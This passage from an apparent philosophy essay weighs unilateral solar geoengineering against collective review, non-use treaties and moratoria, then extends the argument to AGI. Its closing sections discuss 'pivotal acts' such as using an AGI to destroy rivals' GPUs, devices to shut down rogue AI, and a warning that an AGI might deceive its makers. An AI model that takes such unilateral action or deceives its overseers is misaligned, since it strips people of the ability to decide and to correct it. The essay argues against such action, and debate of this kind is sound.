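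Critics of solar geoengineering also point out that it would change the climate on purpose, while warming is a side effect of people heating their homes and driving to work. But a deployer would intend only the cooling, not any drought that resulted. Many philosophers accept that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible if the harm is in proportion to the good, even when causing the same harm deliberately would be wrong. On that view, the drought and the warming are both side effects, so the difference between them is smaller than the critics suggest.

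Intention does matter in another way. A deployer would choose a temperature for everyone and keep the world at it. Emitters have known for decades that the temperature was rising, but they never chose 1.4 °C. Choosing the temperature is closer to governing people than to polluting their air, so it needs the kind of authority we expect of governments.

### Gardiner's reply to the lesser-evil argument

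Preston's *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable* (2011) describes a presumption against geoengineering in environmental ethics, strong enough to make it almost "unthinkable". One reason he considers for suspending the presumption is that geoengineering might be the lesser of two evils. This is probably the most common moral argument for geoengineering, and it is the intuition behind step 4.

The harm of inaction is often used to argue for research. People may one day have to choose between catastrophic warming and geoengineering, the argument goes, and geoengineering might be the lesser evil, so we should do the research now to give them that choice. Gardiner (2010), in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, says such arguments need special scrutiny because despots also like to justify themselves by appealing to the lesser evil. On Gardiner's account, a decision-maker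 would be justified in deploying geoengineering only if they knew that very serious climate impacts were close, that geoengineering was very likely to prevent them and was the only thing likely to, and that its side effects would be minor in comparison. Gardiner thinks it unlikely that anyone would know all of this.

The mortality estimates support his point about side effects, since a 61% chance of doing more good than harm is far from knowledge. He also has a point about the alternatives, because governments that say they face only two evils have often ruled out the better options themselves by not cutting emissions or not paying for sea walls. The lesser-evil argument also tends to assume that governments will keep failing to cut emissions but will run a sunshade responsibly for a century, and anyone who believes both should explain why.

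Gardiner's standard may be too strict, though. If leaders had to know all of these things before acting, hardly any emergency measure would be justified, and waiting for certainty does harm too. His point about alternatives is also much weaker against Oceania than against the United States, because the rich countries refused to cut their emissions and Oceania can't make them.

In *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering* (2012), Gardiner considers and rejects two versions of the argument that desperate nations would be justified in geoengineering and that developed countries should help them by doing the research. He adds that asking only whether deployment is justified hides other ethical questions. For example, a country might be justified in deploying and still owe something to the people it harmed.

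### Nobody consented, but who may decide?

Step 3 is correct about unanimous consent, since requiring it would forbid every option. But Wong noticed that people who write about geoengineering often demand consent and seldom examine what it means. The argument from inaction relies on this omission to get from the fact that nobody has consented to any outcome to the conclusion that anybody may choose one.

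Suppose that ten families own the flats in a building with a leaking roof. Three want a cheap repair, four want a new roof, and three don't want to pay for anything. No plan has everyone's consent, and leaving the roof alone doesn't either, since it ruins the top-floor ceilings. It doesn't follow that the family in flat 4 may tear off the roof on Saturday morning. The families can hold a meeting, vote, and replace the roof if most of them agree. Nobody has to like the result, but everybody had a chance to influence it. (If the roof were about to collapse that night, the family in flat 4 could send for a builder without a meeting. That exception depends on there being no time to ask.)

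The argument from inaction includes only two options, deploying alone or letting the warming continue. A third is to seek authorisation first and accept the answer. This also lacks universal consent, because families on the coast of Bangladesh might not agree to wait. But it gives people more say than the other two, so not every option is unilateral in the sense that matters.

Lawford-Smith, in *Democratic Authority to Geoengineer*, argues that the world's people could in principle authorise a single actor, and that researchers could find out what they wanted by surveying a large representative sample. Her Australian data showed that the public there would refuse. She concludes that if people elsewhere feel the same, deployment by one actor is impermissible. That is very uncertain, because Australians are rich and emit a great deal per person, and people in Dhaka or Lagos might answer differently.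 Still, a representative sample is much easier to organise than a world parliament, so a country that has never asked anyone can't claim that asking is impossible. If the people surveyed said yes, her argument would count in favour of deployment by a single actor.

Step 4 would also permit too much. If any country that judges cooling less harmful than inaction may cool the planet, then any country that judges it more harmful may warm the planet back up, and just as many people would not have agreed. In the model by Heyen and colleagues, a contest like this left the two countries worse off in total than if neither had acted. Step 4 also relies on the actor's own judgement, which invites the unilateralist's curse.

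### The same arguments for slower emissions cuts

The appeal to the poor also seems to justify a slower energy transition, which few who make that appeal want. Clark (2025), in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, starts from the premise that governments should adopt policies that benefit the worst off, barring important reasons to act otherwise. If cooling would benefit the worst off, governments should move towards it. But the worst off also benefit from steel, concrete and shipping, which are hard to produce or run without emissions. If aerosols could offset the extra warming, a slower transition would help the poor even more, so the same premise seems to require that too.

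The argument from cost works in the same way. A slower transition scraps fewer working power stations and gives miners more time to retrain. In economic models of climate policy, cooling consistently makes slower cuts worthwhile. Clark calculates from a 2018 model by Heutel and colleagues that the option of cooling would let humanity emit roughly 600 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 15 years of today's emissions, before the amount in the air peaked.

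Yet almost everyone in the debate, including the modellers, agrees that solar geoengineering should not delay emissions cuts. Clark explains that they mean different things by this. The modellers mean that nobody should emit more than is optimal once cooling is available, while most other people probably mean that nobody should emit more than would have been right without it. The extra 600 billion tonnes would be acceptable by the modellers' standard but would clearly be a delay by the other.

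Clark accepts that slower emissions cuts could bring large benefits, but she objects to what later generations would inherit. They would have to remove the extra carbon dioxide and keep injecting aerosols until they finished, or suffer the termination effect. Using machines to capture 30 billion tonnes a year from the air, the upper end of what some models assume, would take about a quarter of the world's expected energy use in 2100. At that rate, removing 600 billion tonnes would take 20 years. She compares relying on aerosols to an addiction to painkillers, which lets someone keep working while the injury gets worse.

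Supporters of cooling could question whether a slower transition would help the poor, since burning fossil fuels also pollutes the air they breathe. Clark accepts that her conclusion would fail if faster emissions cuts helped the poor more. She doesn't oppose research or eventual deployment.

By her argument, a government could create the harm that it later cites. If it emits more because it expects to cool the planet, it makes the world without cooling worse, and then has a stronger reason to cool. A large emitter could do this even with good intentions, but Oceania could not because its emissions are too small to make a difference.

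### How long a review is worth waiting for

Seeking authorisation takes time, and people suffer in the meantime. To weigh that harm against the benefit of review, consider an invented example in which each year without cooling causes 2 units of harm. A country that acts alone has a 20% chance of making a serious error, such as choosing injection sites that cause droughts, and the error would cause 50 units of harm. A collective review, in which other countries check the plans against their own models, would cut the chance to 10%.

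The review reduces the expected harm of error from 10 units (20% of 50) to 5 units (10% of 50). This 5-unit reduction equals the harm of 2.5 years of delay.

| Length of review | Cost of delay | Expected cost of error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 year | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 2.5 years | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 years | 20 | 5 | 25 |

A review is clearly worthwhile if it takes one year and clearly not if it takes ten. So the harm of inaction limits how long the review may take, but it doesn't show that a country may skip it.

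The limit depends heavily on the numbers. If the error could cost 500 units, perhaps because it started a war, the review would be worth 25 years of delay. At the original cost of error, a review that cut the chance of error only from 20% to 18% would be worth six months. The country that wants to deploy is a poor judge of these numbers. It might put the cost of delay at 5 units a year and its chance of error at 10%, and expect the review to halve that chance. It would then conclude that the review was worth only six months of delay, rather than the 2.5 years the original figures give.

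The country could reply that it will start small and stop if anything goes wrong. This would help with mistakes that show up quickly, but not with a drought that the country could trace to its own particles only after stopping had become dangerous.

The review need not delay cooling if it is done during the decade or more of work on the aircraft, because nobody could start cooling before that work is finished. At present, then, the harm of inaction is a good reason to begin a review and only weakly supports skipping one.

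Once the aircraft are ready, a long deadlock changes the comparison. If the review never reaches a decision, it never reduces the chance of error, and the world loses 2 units a year. After five years, that loss equals the 10 units that the lone country could expect to lose through error. From then on, the unilateralist has the better case on outcomes.

It is hard to tell when a deadlock has become hopeless, because past delay has no bearing on whether to wait longer. Even after ten years, waiting one more year adds only 2 units of harm and avoids 5 if the review then finishes. Opponents of deployment could exploit this by promising every year that a decision was close, and a patient country would wait forever.

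The example counts only outcomes. In a deadlock, the other countries could still complain that one government had chosen the temperature for all of them, as Brazil could when its harvests were good. But they could no longer say that waiting did no harm. They would have to argue that having a say in the decision justified another 2 units of harm every year, much of it to people poorer than themselves.

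## What should hold until an accepted authority exists

No institution is responsible for resolving such a deadlock. The last of the Oxford Principles calls for governance before deployment, but Talati finds no UN agency or other international body able or willing to govern even the research. A body with authority to set the world's temperature is further away still. Requiring governance first can therefore block deployment indefinitely, even if the rule is meant only to delay it.

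The refusal also constrains governments unequally. Those that accept the norm have to wait for an authority, while a government that rejects it can act without one or hold out in the negotiations to create one. Families on the Bangladeshi coast would then wait for as long as the least cooperative government liked.

Several groups have proposed interim rules, which can be told apart fairly well by whom they bind and what would end them. If a rule binds only careful governments, it leaves the decision to careless ones. Adopting a rule that nothing could end amounts to deciding against deployment, even if the rule is called temporary.

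### The non-use agreement

The best-known proposal is *Solar geoengineering: The case for an international non-use agreement* (2022), by Frank Biermann, a political scientist at Utrecht University, and colleagues. It asks governments to make five commitments. According to the campaign's website, Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, three of these are to stop national agencies funding the technology's development, to ban outdoor experiments and to refuse patents. Governments would also promise not to deploy technology developed by others, and to oppose treating solar geoengineering as a policy option in international bodies. Atmospheric and climate research in general would continue.

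Biermann and colleagues argue that nobody can ever fully know the risks and that the hope of a cheap remedy weakens emissions cuts. Their most distinctive claim is that fair global control is impossible under present institutions. Any one of five countries can veto a Security Council resolution, and the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, can't enforce its decisions.

This claim is plausible, but it is based on today's institutions, and a programme might not start before 2040. A ban would also need governing. To stop a free driver from cooling the planet at all, other countries would need much the same monitoring and sanctions as they would to limit it to half a degree of cooling. A ban would be easier to police, though, because any large flight programme would break it and nobody would have to agree on doses, injection sites or compensation. This seems to me the best practical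 argument for non-use.

The campaign's newest argument is more absolute. On 22 November 2026 the UN climate conference in Antalya closed without agreement on its main decision, although the draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5 °C within a few years. Two days later, the University of Amsterdam presented an article by the lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and international co-authors in *Precaution means non-use* (2026). They argue that precaution in international law ordinarily restrains an activity until evidence shows its risks to be acceptable. For solar geoengineering, they say, only full-scale deployment could produce that evidence, and by then people and ecosystems would already be bearing the risks. They conclude that states should not develop, test or deploy it.

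By this reasoning the ban could never end, because nobody may collect the evidence that would end it. The premise is partly right, because the cooling could take decades to detect and changes in regional rainfall are harder still. But laboratory work and small releases can show that a particle destroys too much ozone or clumps together too fast to be useful. A flight that releases a kilogram of it doesn't put the world's rainfall at risk, so the case for banning that flight has to rest on McKinnon's worry that research might create momentum.

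Wewerinke-Singh describes using aerosols to manage an overshoot as answering one experiment on the climate with another. That is a fair description, but refusing to use aerosols doesn't stop the overshoot.

The proposed non-use agreement has considerable support. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign counted more than 600 academic supporters in *Precaution Means Non-Use*, its reply to the UN Environment Programme's working paper. In 2023, African environment ministers called for a global mechanism for non-use, and the European Parliament asked for an international agreement. But the agreement is still a proposal, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined, so Stardust could ignore its ban on outdoor experiments unless the countries where the company works signed up.

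A ban with no condition for ending it can still end gradually, as members that feel threatened leave. The treaty against landmines, for example, has about 160 members, but the United States, China, Russia and India never joined, and in 2025 five members on or near Russia's border decided to leave.

### Who speaks for vulnerable countries

One of the critics' two main complaints about the campaign is that it suppresses research. When the UN Environment Programme published its working paper in May 2026, Joshua Horton told SRM360 that the agency had recognised that some supporters of non-use were "actively trying to suppress research and debate". Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors call it a misconception that arguing for restrictions silences anyone. They are right, since an open letter stops nobody from publishing. But a government that adopted the commitments would cut off money and forbid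 experiments, which would prevent some research.

It isn't clear where climate research ends and preparation for solar geoengineering begins. Suppose a publicly funded team models how injecting sulphate at four latitudes would change the monsoon. This is climate research, but it also helps anyone who wants to design an injection programme, so officials would have to draw the line case by case.

The second complaint is that academics in safe countries are deciding for people in dangerous ones. *Solar radiation modification is risky, but so is rejecting it* (Wieners and colleagues, 2023) states the basic idea in its title. Bangladesh might want cooling in 2045, and if countries agree now to prevent anyone from learning how to do it, they are making that choice for Bangladesh.

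Both sides claim to speak for the same people. The HOME Alliance called using geoengineering to manage overshoot "a death sentence for the Global Majority world" in a statement published at the end of the Antalya conference (Global Justice Ecology Project, 2026). Supporters of research point to the heat deaths that cooling might prevent in the same countries.

The governments concerned have mostly sided with the campaign so far. Besides the African ministers, Pacific island states led by Fiji, which have as much to lose from warming as anyone, have pressed for stronger warnings against geoengineering. It is hard to accuse European professors of overruling governments that agree with them. But ministers don't settle the matter for their scientists or for later governments. Kwesi Quagraine, a lecturer at the University of Cape Coast in Ghana, welcomed the UN agency's attention to African scientists,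 whose work it cited, but objected to its subtitle, which states that the evidence "does not support" solar radiation modification as a viable solution. He thinks this runs together two different scientific positions. (A lack of evidence that something works is certainly different from evidence that it doesn't.)

So the complaint has some force against a permanent rule but much less against a temporary one. African and Pacific governments are entitled to refuse for now, and later governments should be able to reverse that decision.

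### Research without deployment

The British government supports responsible research and opposes deployment. UN bodies have leaned the same way. The Environment Programme's working paper found that solar geoengineering was not currently a viable response, but treated further research under globally coordinated oversight as prudent. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board, as summarised by United Nations University, recommends applying the precautionary principle, setting up a scientific forum and supporting a global review that would assess solar geoengineering alongside emissions cuts. Andrea Hinwood, the Environment Programme's chief scientist, told Inside Climate News that it was "naive to ignore a group of technologies that could have global implications" (*UN Sessions on Solar Geoengineering Trigger Unease*).

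Talati makes the best case for this position. She argues that if open research can't succeed, companies and armed forces will do the research where nobody can watch, so she wants a coordinated body that sets and enforces standards.

Her example of what happens without one is a 2024 experiment in Alameda, California. Researchers led by the University of Washington sprayed sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, the USS *Hornet*, to test equipment for brightening clouds. They had checked that the experiment was legal but did not consult residents beforehand, and local officials learned its full scope only after it had begun. The city council stopped it, although independent studies found no harm to health or the environment.

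The example supports her less than it seems, because Harvard's SCoPEx had an advisory committee and never flew either. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reports that some outdoor projects whose researchers wrote their own codes of conduct have gone ahead and others have not. The five British experiments will be a better test of whether oversight helps.

Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors object that taking part in the governance of research is no substitute for the power to decide. They also point out that more knowledge would not solve some of the problems. More research flights won't settle who has the right to choose a temperature. They might show that the particles do too much damage for anyone to want them, which would make the question less urgent.

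Governed research is a weak interim rule because British funders can bind only the teams they pay. The position also includes no account of when deployment would become acceptable, so the research can produce excellent evidence that no one has authority to act on.

### Preparing for an emergency

Some people would go further and prepare for deployment. SRM360 sets out the reasoning in a chart. If the world stopped emitting carbon dioxide, warming would stop but not reverse, and removing carbon would lower temperatures only slowly. Reflecting sunlight could offset the warming while emissions cuts and carbon removal took effect. The aircraft would take a decade or more to develop, so a government that started only after a disaster would have to wait years for them or use ones developed in a hurry.

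Preparation can mean working on institutions or on the technology itself. The Centre for Future Generations has written a guide to help policymakers test governance arrangements against its scenarios for 2036, which requires no hardware. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) argues that the world hasn't decided whether to use the technology, but that engineered particles can help build the measuring tools any decision would need. This may well be true, but one of the co-authors, Amyad Spector, is a founder of Stardust, which makes engineered particles.

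A finished fleet would be more serious. It would bind nobody and would shorten the time other countries had to respond. Rivals would probably take it for the first stage of deployment, as the teams in the London war game did with suspected research flights. Its end condition is also the vaguest of all, since "in an emergency" leaves open who declares one, and a threshold such as 1.5 °C would already be about to trigger deployment. I think the case for preparing institutions and instruments is strong, but the case for preparing aircraft is much weaker, at least until a body exists that could ground them.

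### What governments have done

The nearest thing to a worldwide rule is a 2010 decision by members of the Convention on Biological Diversity. It is more tentative than a moratorium, though campaigners call it one. According to the text in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, members invite governments "to consider the guidance" that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and appropriate consideration of the risks. The guidance applies while there are no effective global controls. Small studies in a controlled setting are exempt if researchers need specific data and assess the impacts first.

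This rule, at least, could end, but the members appointed nobody to judge when the science is adequate. In 2012 they noted that there was no common understanding of where to place a control mechanism. The exemption for studies is also hard to reconcile with the newer argument for non-use. If only full deployment can produce the evidence, no permitted study could meet the condition the members set in 2010.

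Members have hardly enforced it either. When the convention's secretariat asked them in 2013 and 2015 what they had done to follow the decision, five replied: Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia. In a later decision, reproduced in InforMEA's *climate related geoengineering*, members noted that "very few Parties" had responded and that more research was needed.

In Cali in 2024, members reaffirmed the decision and urged one another to implement it. ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering, reports in *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) that the Pacific islands had also secured a paragraph expressing deep concern about uncontrolled field experiments. Saudi Arabia objected in the final session, which was enough to delete the paragraph under the consensus rule. This was unilateral spoiling, in this case of a warning. The next conference closed in Yerevan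 on 31 October 2026, and eight days later the HOME Alliance (2026) was still asking governments to uphold the "de facto moratorium". Members will next meet in Quito in 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

In February 2024 Switzerland proposed that the UN Environment Assembly set up a group of experts to examine solar geoengineering. African governments, supported by Colombia, Mexico and some Pacific islands, wanted a commitment to non-use and feared that such a group would make the technology respectable. According to Legal Planet's *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* (2024), the United States was reluctant because it resisted governance, even under a president who had made emissions cuts a priority. One delegate attributed the divisions to different world views and said every country has a right to its own. Switzerland withdrew the proposal. The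 assembly met again in December 2025, but by Lazard's account of November 2026 governments had still not adopted a resolution.

Individual governments have moved faster, in different directions. Under Florida's 2025 law, anyone who releases substances to change the weather or the sunlight faces up to five years in prison. Neither that law nor Tennessee's 2024 ban makes an exception for careful researchers. Talati links such proposals partly to the debunked belief that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying. There is no federal ban, and in May 2026 two members of the House science committee were still asking the government's ocean and atmosphere agency for a briefing on oversight, according to the mailing list digest *Weekly Solar Geoengineering Updates* (2026).

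| Present rule | Who is bound | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity convention decision, 2010 | Nobody in law, and the US is not a member | Adequate science, with no appointed judge |
| EU governments' call for a moratorium, 2026 | Nobody outside the EU, though it guides what member states say abroad | A new common position |
| British policy against deployment | Ministers, plus conditions on researchers they fund | A change of mind by ministers |
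| Tennessee and Florida bans | Anyone making releases within the state | Repeal |

None of these measures would stop the United States or China from cooling the planet. The state bans are the strictest but also the least suited to the problem, because particles released over Mexico would drift across Florida whatever its legislators had decided.

### A moratorium that could end

A time-limited moratorium on deployment would do better on both questions. The Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former political leaders and officials chaired by Pascal Lamy, recommended one in *Reducing the Risks of Climate Overshoot* (2023). It called on countries to ban deployment and any large outdoor experiment that could do significant harm across borders, while expanding research and starting talks on governance. In 2024 the EU's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors also proposed a moratorium in Europe,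 with the evidence reviewed every five to ten years.

Someone would have to define "large". The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology describes small experiments as releasing between a kilogram and a ton of material and intermediate ones as releasing up to 1,000 tonnes. Pinatubo released about 15,000 times that upper amount in sulphur dioxide. A limit set somewhere in that range of experiments would allow the research Talati wants and still forbid anything that could change the climate.

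A ban on deployment alone would do very little harm at first, because nobody will have a fleet of suitable aircraft for a decade or so. The non-use agreement would do more harm, because it also stops development. If governments dropped it in 2040, they would still need about a decade to develop the aircraft.

The rule for lifting a moratorium matters as much as its length. Suppose twenty governments hold one together, and each has an independent 16% chance of misjudging whether to end it, as in the earlier examples of the unilateralist's curse. If all twenty must agree to lift it, there is a 97% chance that at least one will block lifting it when it should end. If it lapses unless all twenty renew it, there is the same chance that it will end too early. If fifteen of the twenty must agree to lift it, they will wrongly keep it about 9% of the time and almost never lift it too early. Governments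 that rely on the same climate models would do worse, but the ranking of the three rules should hold.

A fixed review date also needs a default. I would have the moratorium continue unless a large majority voted to end it, subject to conditions that an outside body could check, such as a working network for detecting releases and an agreed plan for phasing a programme out. Opponents could still vote against ending it every time, but they would have to do so in public, on a date they had accepted, and explain their vote to the countries that wanted cooling.

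A moratorium would have to include the ten states that Horton and colleagues think could build the aircraft, above all the United States and China. A treaty among those ten could bind nearly everyone capable of deployment, but Bangladesh and the Sahel would have no say unless countries outside the ten also voted on lifting the moratorium.

The United States and China have little reason to sign a moratorium on deployment out of respect for anyone's consent, but they might sign one because they distrust each other. Each would get a promise from the other not to deploy, and inspectors to check it. The American and Chinese teams in the war game refused limits on their own research, but a moratorium on deployment wouldn't limit research.

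## How far decisions about AGI resemble solar geoengineering

A moratorium on aerosol injection would sacrifice little at first, but companies are already trying to build AGI. One argument against making them wait for permission closely resembles the argument from inaction for cooling the planet. Building AGI exposes everyone to the risk of losing control of it, but a developer who refrains may leave the decision to less careful rivals. A government that blocks AGI by force imposes its judgement on the world, and if nobody builds it, people go on dying of diseases that it might have cured. Nobody has asked the people affected in any of these cases. So every option is unilateral, the argument goes, and acting alone can't be an objection to any of them.

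The argument combines the idea that waiting for AGI leads to deaths with the idea that a single group may have to act for everyone because no competent authority will. These ideas usually come from different people.

### The deaths that AGI might prevent

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom (2026), one of the three philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" is just as true. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

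His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

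Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the decision to that of a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. This describes the odds well, but the patient chooses for herself and she alone bears the risk. (Morrow and colleagues gave up the medical model for large aerosol experiments for much the same reason.) Suppose again that success would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, and someone with 60 years left only 25%. If the risk is 40%, launching is good for the first person and bad for the second. Bostrom recognises this conflict, and says people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. So even if everyone agreed on the risk, they would still need a way to decide whose interests come first.

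Bostrom doesn't claim to have settled the question. His models count only people who are already alive, and he writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that it leaves out other important factors. In the comments, a reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration anyway, and Bostrom replied that he would not endorse its moral standpoint all things considered. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom therefore supplies a premise for the argument that every option is unilateral, but he doesn't supply its conclusion.

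### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky and Soares worry that AGI will kill everyone unless somebody prevents it. Even if one company could build a safe AGI, careless companies might build unsafe ones soon afterwards. A pivotal act is a step by a single actor that would end this danger, for instance by making it impossible for others to build unsafe ones. The discussion under *Pivotal acts means something specific* gives a stricter definition, in which the act must make a large positive difference a billion years later. By that definition, delaying AGI by five years counts only if somebody has a plan for using the time. Aerosol injection would fail the same test if governments used it to put off cutting emissions.

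Soares comes closest to saying outright that somebody may have to act for everyone. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he answers people who ask whether a small group should have so much control. He would prefer a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration, but since there isn't one, he writes, preventing a catastrophe "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero". The title is a warning that these people should protect the future without shaping it to their own taste.

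Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the chips that companies use to train AI. He argues, in a passage Andrew Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He says he deliberately chose a frightening example so that nobody could pretend a real pivotal act would be mild.

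Critch, an AI researcher, had already set out the reasoning behind such plans in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022):

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

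Critch accepts the first two steps, though he would say that "the world" rather than "the group" lets the projects continue. He denies that the third follows. A company on the way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It could show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they could then help regulate the industry. He thinks humanity may well need a way to disable hardware in an emergency, but that AGI companies should not build it.

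He also thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does damage. Other companies would fear sabotage and race harder to build AGI first. The company planning the act would need staff willing to attack other people's property, and one of them might eventually turn on the company. AGI looks worse than aerosols here. A country that secretly planned to cool the planet might alarm its rivals, as the suspicions in the London war game did, but it would give them no reason to skip safety checks on their own projects.

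Critch suggests replacing the pivotal act with a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of the change. In his example, several states and companies would secure the internet and install devices that could shut down computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this was also frightening once somebody filled in the details. He asked who would control the devices and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored.

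A group of states can coerce people as thoroughly as a company can. But if several states each controlled part of the system, any of them could refuse to cooperate if the others abused it, a check that a company controlling all of it would not face. Smith objects to a lone country setting the world's temperature because everyone else would depend on its goodwill. That objection applies more strongly to a company that could destroy any computer it liked.

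A better criticism of Critch is that he may expect too much of outsiders. One reader asked what good it does to call something the United Nations' job if you can't get the United Nations to care. In the discussion of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, another commenter described a view that avoids this problem, which is that regulating AI is hard but necessary because a unilateral act would be so bad. Few people would want a company to burn anyone's chips if governments were easy to persuade in time, so most of the disagreement is about how hard that is.

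Some critics also doubt that safety ever comes from a single heroic act. In the discussion of the strict definition, one critic argues that soldiers could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but that nuclear power stations are mostly safe because engineers have added many layers of protection. A defender of pivotal acts replies that AGI is unprecedented, so general lessons about complex systems may not apply to it. He might be right, but the lack of precedents also gives the company planning such an act a reason to doubt its plan.

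### The same argument applied to aerosols

Nothing in the claim that every option is unilateral is specific to AI. In general form, the argument is that if every available option affects people who never agreed to it, an actor may take whichever option it judges best. A simple test is to apply the same argument to releasing aerosols.

If a country could act alone because warming also affects people who never agreed to it, India could start cooling the planet tomorrow, provided it had the aircraft. It could continue after the UN General Assembly had voted against it by a large majority, because the vote would also impose an outcome on people who disagreed. A company could ignore a legal ban on the same grounds. The argument therefore permits deployment that breaks a rule as well as deployment where no rule exists. It would also permit Brazil to bomb the aircraft if Brazil judged that cooling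 was the greater harm.

Justifying unilateral action by the harm of inaction has results just as strange within AI. It would permit a company to build AGI because people would die if it refrained. It would also permit a government to destroy the company's data centre because allowing the work would risk everyone's life, and an employee to publish the trained system on the internet because keeping it secret would leave one company in charge of the future. Each of them would defeat what another is trying to do.

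Most people who read these examples will probably conclude that rogue deployment is wrong. If it is, the fact that nobody consented to any option can't be enough to justify acting alone. Someone who still thinks a company may act alone on AGI has to point to a relevant difference, such as the danger of extinction or the lack of time. This may be a good argument, but it needs evidence about the danger and the time, and the claim that every option is unilateral adds nothing to it.

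The claim also treats affecting people and deciding for them as the same thing. A company that launches AGI, or destroys everyone else's chips, decides for the whole world, while a company that refrains decides only what it will do itself and leaves governments and other companies free to choose. Refraining also isn't a decision that preventable deaths should continue, unless that company is the only one that could prevent them. A treaty on AGI would affect people who opposed it, as any law does, but their governments could argue against it and vote to change it.

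A defender of acting alone could instead accept the result of the test. He might say, for example, that it would be right to release a harmless virus that made people immune to a deadly disease, even without anyone's approval. This position is consistent and doesn't require him to endorse every rogue deployer. On this view, Make Sunsets might have been entitled to act in principle and wrong only about whether a few grams of sulphur dioxide would help.

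But a consistent defender must then allow others the same freedom, including rivals who want to stop his own project. He must also explain why the unilateralist's curse doesn't apply to him when equally well-meaning people with the same evidence disagree. He could say that only the actor who is actually right has permission. That avoids the contradiction but doesn't help anyone decide, because India and Brazil would both believe they were right.

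He might also limit the permission to emergencies in which a catastrophe is close and nearly certain, and no legitimate body could act in time. This position is much better and resembles Gardiner's conditions for choosing a lesser evil. It would rule out a rogue aerosol programme today. It would also rule out most pivotal acts, because the company would have to be nearly certain that its own AGI was under control while using it to attack the rest of the industry. Critch warns that an AGI might be deceiving its makers at this point.

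### Where the two cases differ

The remaining question is whether AGI differs enough from solar geoengineering to need a separate rule. The table compares the two on eight features. The last column shows whether each difference strengthens or weakens the case for using a shared procedure for AGI, in which others must approve the decision.

| Feature | Solar geoengineering | AGI | Case for a shared procedure |
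|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Billions of dollars a year and a new kind of aircraft | Huge data centres for whoever leads, much less for whoever copies | Stronger, because the number of possible actors grows |
| Capable actors | About ten states, only two of which could resist strong opposition | Several companies, with leads of a few months | Stronger, because one optimist is enough |
| Private gain | Contractors earn fees, but the cooling reaches everyone | Profit, power and fame for whoever succeeds | Stronger, because good intentions are a weaker safeguard |
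| Visibility | Thousands of flights a year | Work inside buildings that also do ordinary computing | Weaker, because cheating is easier |
| Reversibility | Easy to stop early, dangerous to stop suddenly later | Nobody can recall a published system or one that has escaped control | Stronger, because mistakes may be final |
| Effect of one actor's restraint | Probably no deployment for now | Probably a delay of months | Weaker for restraint by one actor, stronger for a joint rule |
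| Harm of waiting | Perhaps 400,000 deaths a year in 2080, with even the sign uncertain | Up to 62 million deaths a year, if AGI could prevent them all | Weaker, especially if the procedure is slow |
| Chance of human extinction | No serious estimate of a large one | From a few per cent to near certainty, by different estimates | Stronger for builders, but also the best excuse for blocking them by force |

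How easily a technology can be copied matters more than how much it costs to develop. India would need years to build its tankers even if the United States published every design. An AI system is a file, so once a company has paid to train one and released it, other people can download it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which by DeepSeek's own tests roughly matched a model OpenAI had announced four months earlier, and anyone with suitable computers could run it. Bostrom worries that after a long pause people might be able to run dangerous systems on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody could govern that.

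He also writes that it is unclear who is ahead in AI, and that the leader's advantage is only "a small number of months". So several companies will probably be in a position to launch at roughly the same time. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, five independent judges would wrongly go ahead with a harmful scheme 58% of the time. AI companies may do worse than that, because people who think AGI is too dangerous to build seldom found companies to build it. (They do share much of their evidence, which reduces the effect.)

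AGI also poses a free-driver problem. Suppose five companies could all launch AGI, and would prefer to spend 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 more years on safety work. Since nobody can undo a launch, the company that prefers 0 years sets the date for everyone. If launching a year too early is three times as bad as launching a year too late, the best wait by Weitzman's reasoning is 4 years. A rule requiring three quarters of the companies to agree to a launch would produce this result, but it would still leave out everyone who doesn't own an AI company.

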